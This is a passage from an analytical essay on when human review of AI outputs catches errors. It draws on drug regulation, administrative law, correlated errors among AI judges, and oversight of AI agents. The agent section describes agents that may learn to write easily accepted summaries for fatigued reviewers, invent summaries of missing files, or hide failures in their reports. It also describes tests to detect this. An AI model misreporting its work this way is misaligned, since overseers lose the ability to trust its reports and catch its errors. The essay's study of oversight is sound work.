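| One reviewer, with every change rechecked | 36.5 | 10 | 46.5 | 375 |

Adding one reviewer causes far more errors but less harm. This could happen when sorting side-effect reports, where missing a serious report is much worse than upgrading a trivial one. Review reduces harm here as long as an AI error is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a false override. For doses in a manufacturing procedure, the two kinds of error could be equally dangerous, in which case the company would be better off without this reviewer.

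Rechecking changes takes little work because the record identifies them. The second person reads about 115 changes, whereas finding the remaining AI errors would mean rereading all 10,000 outputs. A company could also let reviewers query an output but not change it until someone has confirmed the correction against the source.

The case against review also depends on knowing that the AI is that accurate. A company would need to check about 600 outputs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below 0.5%.

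The essay's conclusion is stronger than its medical evidence supports. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on 302 of those cases. In another comparison the essay cites, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access, all of which drug reviewers normally have. Medical Economics notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that one co-author runs an AI health company while another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

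The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on a measurable task does not necessarily improve care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

Whether human review improves on the AI alone can also depend on how success is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Teams of specialists and AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings. But specialists who used a transparent AI to check their own work often did better than the AI on the total counts that matter to clinicians.

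A person can also be worse than an AI at a task and still check the AI's work. A physician who writes worse summaries than an AI can still check whether a dose in the AI's summary is correct. This is much less true of judgements such as whether someone is lying, because checking the answer means making the judgement again. The argument against human review is therefore strongest for judgements that the AI has proved better at making, and weakest for facts a reviewer can look up.

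### Giving reasons and answering for them

There are reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that officials should usually have to think through a decision and state the reasons themselves, except in simple, low-stakes cases such as an online fishing licence. He discusses Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits for a human referee to review, which was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale worries that the AI would supply plausible reasons and the referee would merely sign them.

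He supports this with an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had relied on a summary of people's submissions about a sacred site. The judges held that the minister had to consider what the submissions said, because a summary was only someone else's view of them. Pasquale wants a minister to consider the arguments that could decide the case, but does not think this requires reading all 700 pages of a file. By that standard, an official who read only Elsa's summary would not have considered the evidence.

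American law emphasises explanation more than consideration. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, still requires substantial human involvement. They criticise a government proposal to give a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated plan to repeal regulations. They think an agency that merely approved such a plan would have given up its duty to deliberate, though they call this analysis provisional. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) points out that scholars writing about this part of the law have assumed the decision-makers are human.

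*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient for an agency's authority. A company whose drug the FDA rejects needs reasons it can challenge, even if the AI that helped reject the drug is nearly always right.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes another way to provide accountability, through new kinds of records that would let outsiders audit an AI's reasoning. It points out that any reasons an AI has for a decision lie in internal patterns that people cannot yet interpret. If such records worked, an agency might be able to explain a decision even if no official had worked through all the evidence, but the proposal depends on further investment in auditing technology.

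Accountability justifies having a person make the decision, however many errors they miss, but it is not evidence that the person will catch errors. If an official rejects a drug because of a study that Elsa invented, the company can challenge a named person, but the reason for the rejection is still false. An agency can therefore require a human decision-maker and also use other methods to find errors.

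### Keeping review as one control among several

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, takes a middle position. It argues for keeping human oversight, but says organisations should first decide what it is for, such as finding errors or giving people a way to challenge decisions. They should then design the work around that purpose, using evidence about how people interact with AI. Oversight would be one layer of risk control, and organisations would not expect a person to catch everything the other layers miss.

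An imaginary hospital where doctors check an AI's treatment plans illustrates the danger of untested review. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor approved them, even if the doctor's review made them no more accurate. The same could happen with a procedure that quality staff have approved.

Under this approach, a company would test its reviewers as it tests a camera that inspects vials, and would change or remove a review that failed. Green also wants evidence that oversight works, but he would require it before anyone uses the tool, while a company that tests its existing reviewers may rely on them until the results arrive. Requiring evidence first is safer for a new use with serious consequences. Green also thinks that effective review could make an unjust tool look more acceptable, and testing detection rates would not address that problem.

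### What could replace human review?

The alternatives differ in the errors they catch and in how many of the first AI's blind spots they share.

| Safeguard | Errors it suits | Blind spots shared with the first AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent calculation from raw data | Wrong results and analyses | Few, unless the data are wrong |
| Source-matching software | Invented citations, altered doses | Few for exact matches, but omissions remain |
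| Second AI | Many kinds, including some omissions | Many |
| Human review of uncertain cases | Errors the first AI is unsure about | Every error it makes confidently |
| Refusing the use | All of the AI's errors | None, but human errors remain |

In an independent calculation, someone works out the answer without seeing the AI's. A statistician could recalculate a drug's effect from the trial data using ordinary statistical software and compare the result with the AI's summary. No published study appears to measure how many AI errors this catches in regulatory documents, but *Beyond AI advice* recently tested a procedure based on independent judgement. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Across 10 datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the procedure from existing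 decisions rather than having people follow it. A second person would have been needed in 22–49% of cases.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. By comparison, people who received wrong advice that contradicted their own answer kept their answer 80% of the time. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time on average, and the procedure might not help with a much better one. If the AI is right 99.5% of the time, each person is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final error rate is 1.1%, more than double the AI's own rate of 0.5%. If each person is right 95% of the time, the final error rate is 0.3%, which is lower than the AI's.

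Source-matching software can check whether a cited document exists and whether a dose in a summary matches the trial report. Evidence of how well it works on regulatory documents also seems to be missing. The closest recent example is *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which turns legal requirements into formal rules and tests whether an agency's explanation of a decision satisfies them. An explanation could pass that test and still rest on a false fact. Exact matching is unlikely to invent things as a language model does, but it would not reveal that a summary had left out a death. If the software uses another language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the summary.

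How similar those mistakes are matters for any second AI. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of 10 AI judges. Together, the 10 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

effective number of judges = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

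If the errors of AI judges have a correlation of 0.21, no number of judges would be worth more than about 4.8 independent ones. Two AI checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were unrelated, but about 2.9% at this correlation.

Choosing a different kind of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were also correlated between language models and models built to make decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. The risk may be greatest when both models come from one family, a problem that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes for clinical text. A second AI is still useful because it can check every output without getting tired, but the company should measure how many known errors it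 catches and not rely on how often it agrees with the first AI.

A company could also send human reviewers only the cases the AI is unsure about. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose this for radiology. AI would clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. They want pilot studies first.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why sending an AI's uncertain cases to people may not be enough. The AI was wrong on about 76 of the 122 questions where it had low confidence, so low confidence did help identify many of its errors. But one form of AI assistance produced no significant gain in people's accuracy on those 76 questions. People adopted the AI's wrong suggestion 61% of the time, and when they rejected it, they were right only 28.9% of the time. The AI's uncertain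 cases may simply be hard for everyone. Checking a random sample of its confident outputs would at least help estimate how many errors never reach a reviewer.

Refusing to allow AI for a task removes all of the AI's errors, along with any benefit. The EU's draft rules for drug factories would do this for language models in critical applications. How much is lost depends on how well people did the work before and on whether the AI improved anything that matters. Little may be lost by refusing a tool like the one in the Kenyan trial, which improved documentation but not the main clinical result. If people working alone make more errors than the AI would, refusal could harm patients.

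### AI agents

All these choices are harder with an AI agent. Suppose an agent prepares a drug safety report in 40 steps, including searching databases, selecting cases, calculating rates and drafting text. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, about a third of its reports will contain at least one error. A reviewer who sees only the report may be unable to tell that an early search missed a file.

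Asking someone to approve every step is not a good solution either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "impossible by construction" for an agent on a long task. A person could monitor the agent and step in, but would need a way to tell a bad action from an unusual one. Reviewing the agent's overall performance later requires a record of its actions and finds individual harms late.

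*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work also makes people worse at checking it. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can follow them. People who get repeated approval requests stop reading them closely, and they lose practice at the underlying task. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The evidence for lost skill is still early, and the paper presents this effect of training as a possibility.

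They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. The second is that better explanations would help. They agree, but say that explanations do nothing about fatigue and can mislead. The third is that the agent could be trained better. They reply that this isn't enough if the training relies on approval from people who have stopped checking.

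Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping people for decisions that need judgement, while software would check the rest. An agent could stop before a consequential action, and otherwise finish a unit of work and show all its changes together. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval, and should regularly do the task without AI. Most of these ideas come from research on earlier kinds of automation, and the paper does not test how well they work in combination when applied to agents.

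The paper also suggests testing the agent and the reviewer separately. Planted errors would show whether the reviewer is still checking. Testers could ask the agent to summarize a file they have deleted and see whether it reports that the file is missing or invents a summary. They could also compare the agent's account of its work with the log of what it did, because an agent can conceal a failure in its own report, which could mislead a reviewer who relies on that report to decide where to look.

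Someone can answer for an agent's work without having checked every step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds the person in charge responsible for explaining and justifying the agenda they gave the agent, which is separate from blame for the result. A safety manager could defend telling an agent to include every reported death and to stop if a database was unavailable, but would find it much harder to defend telling it to "find the relevant cases" without ever having decided what counted as relevant.
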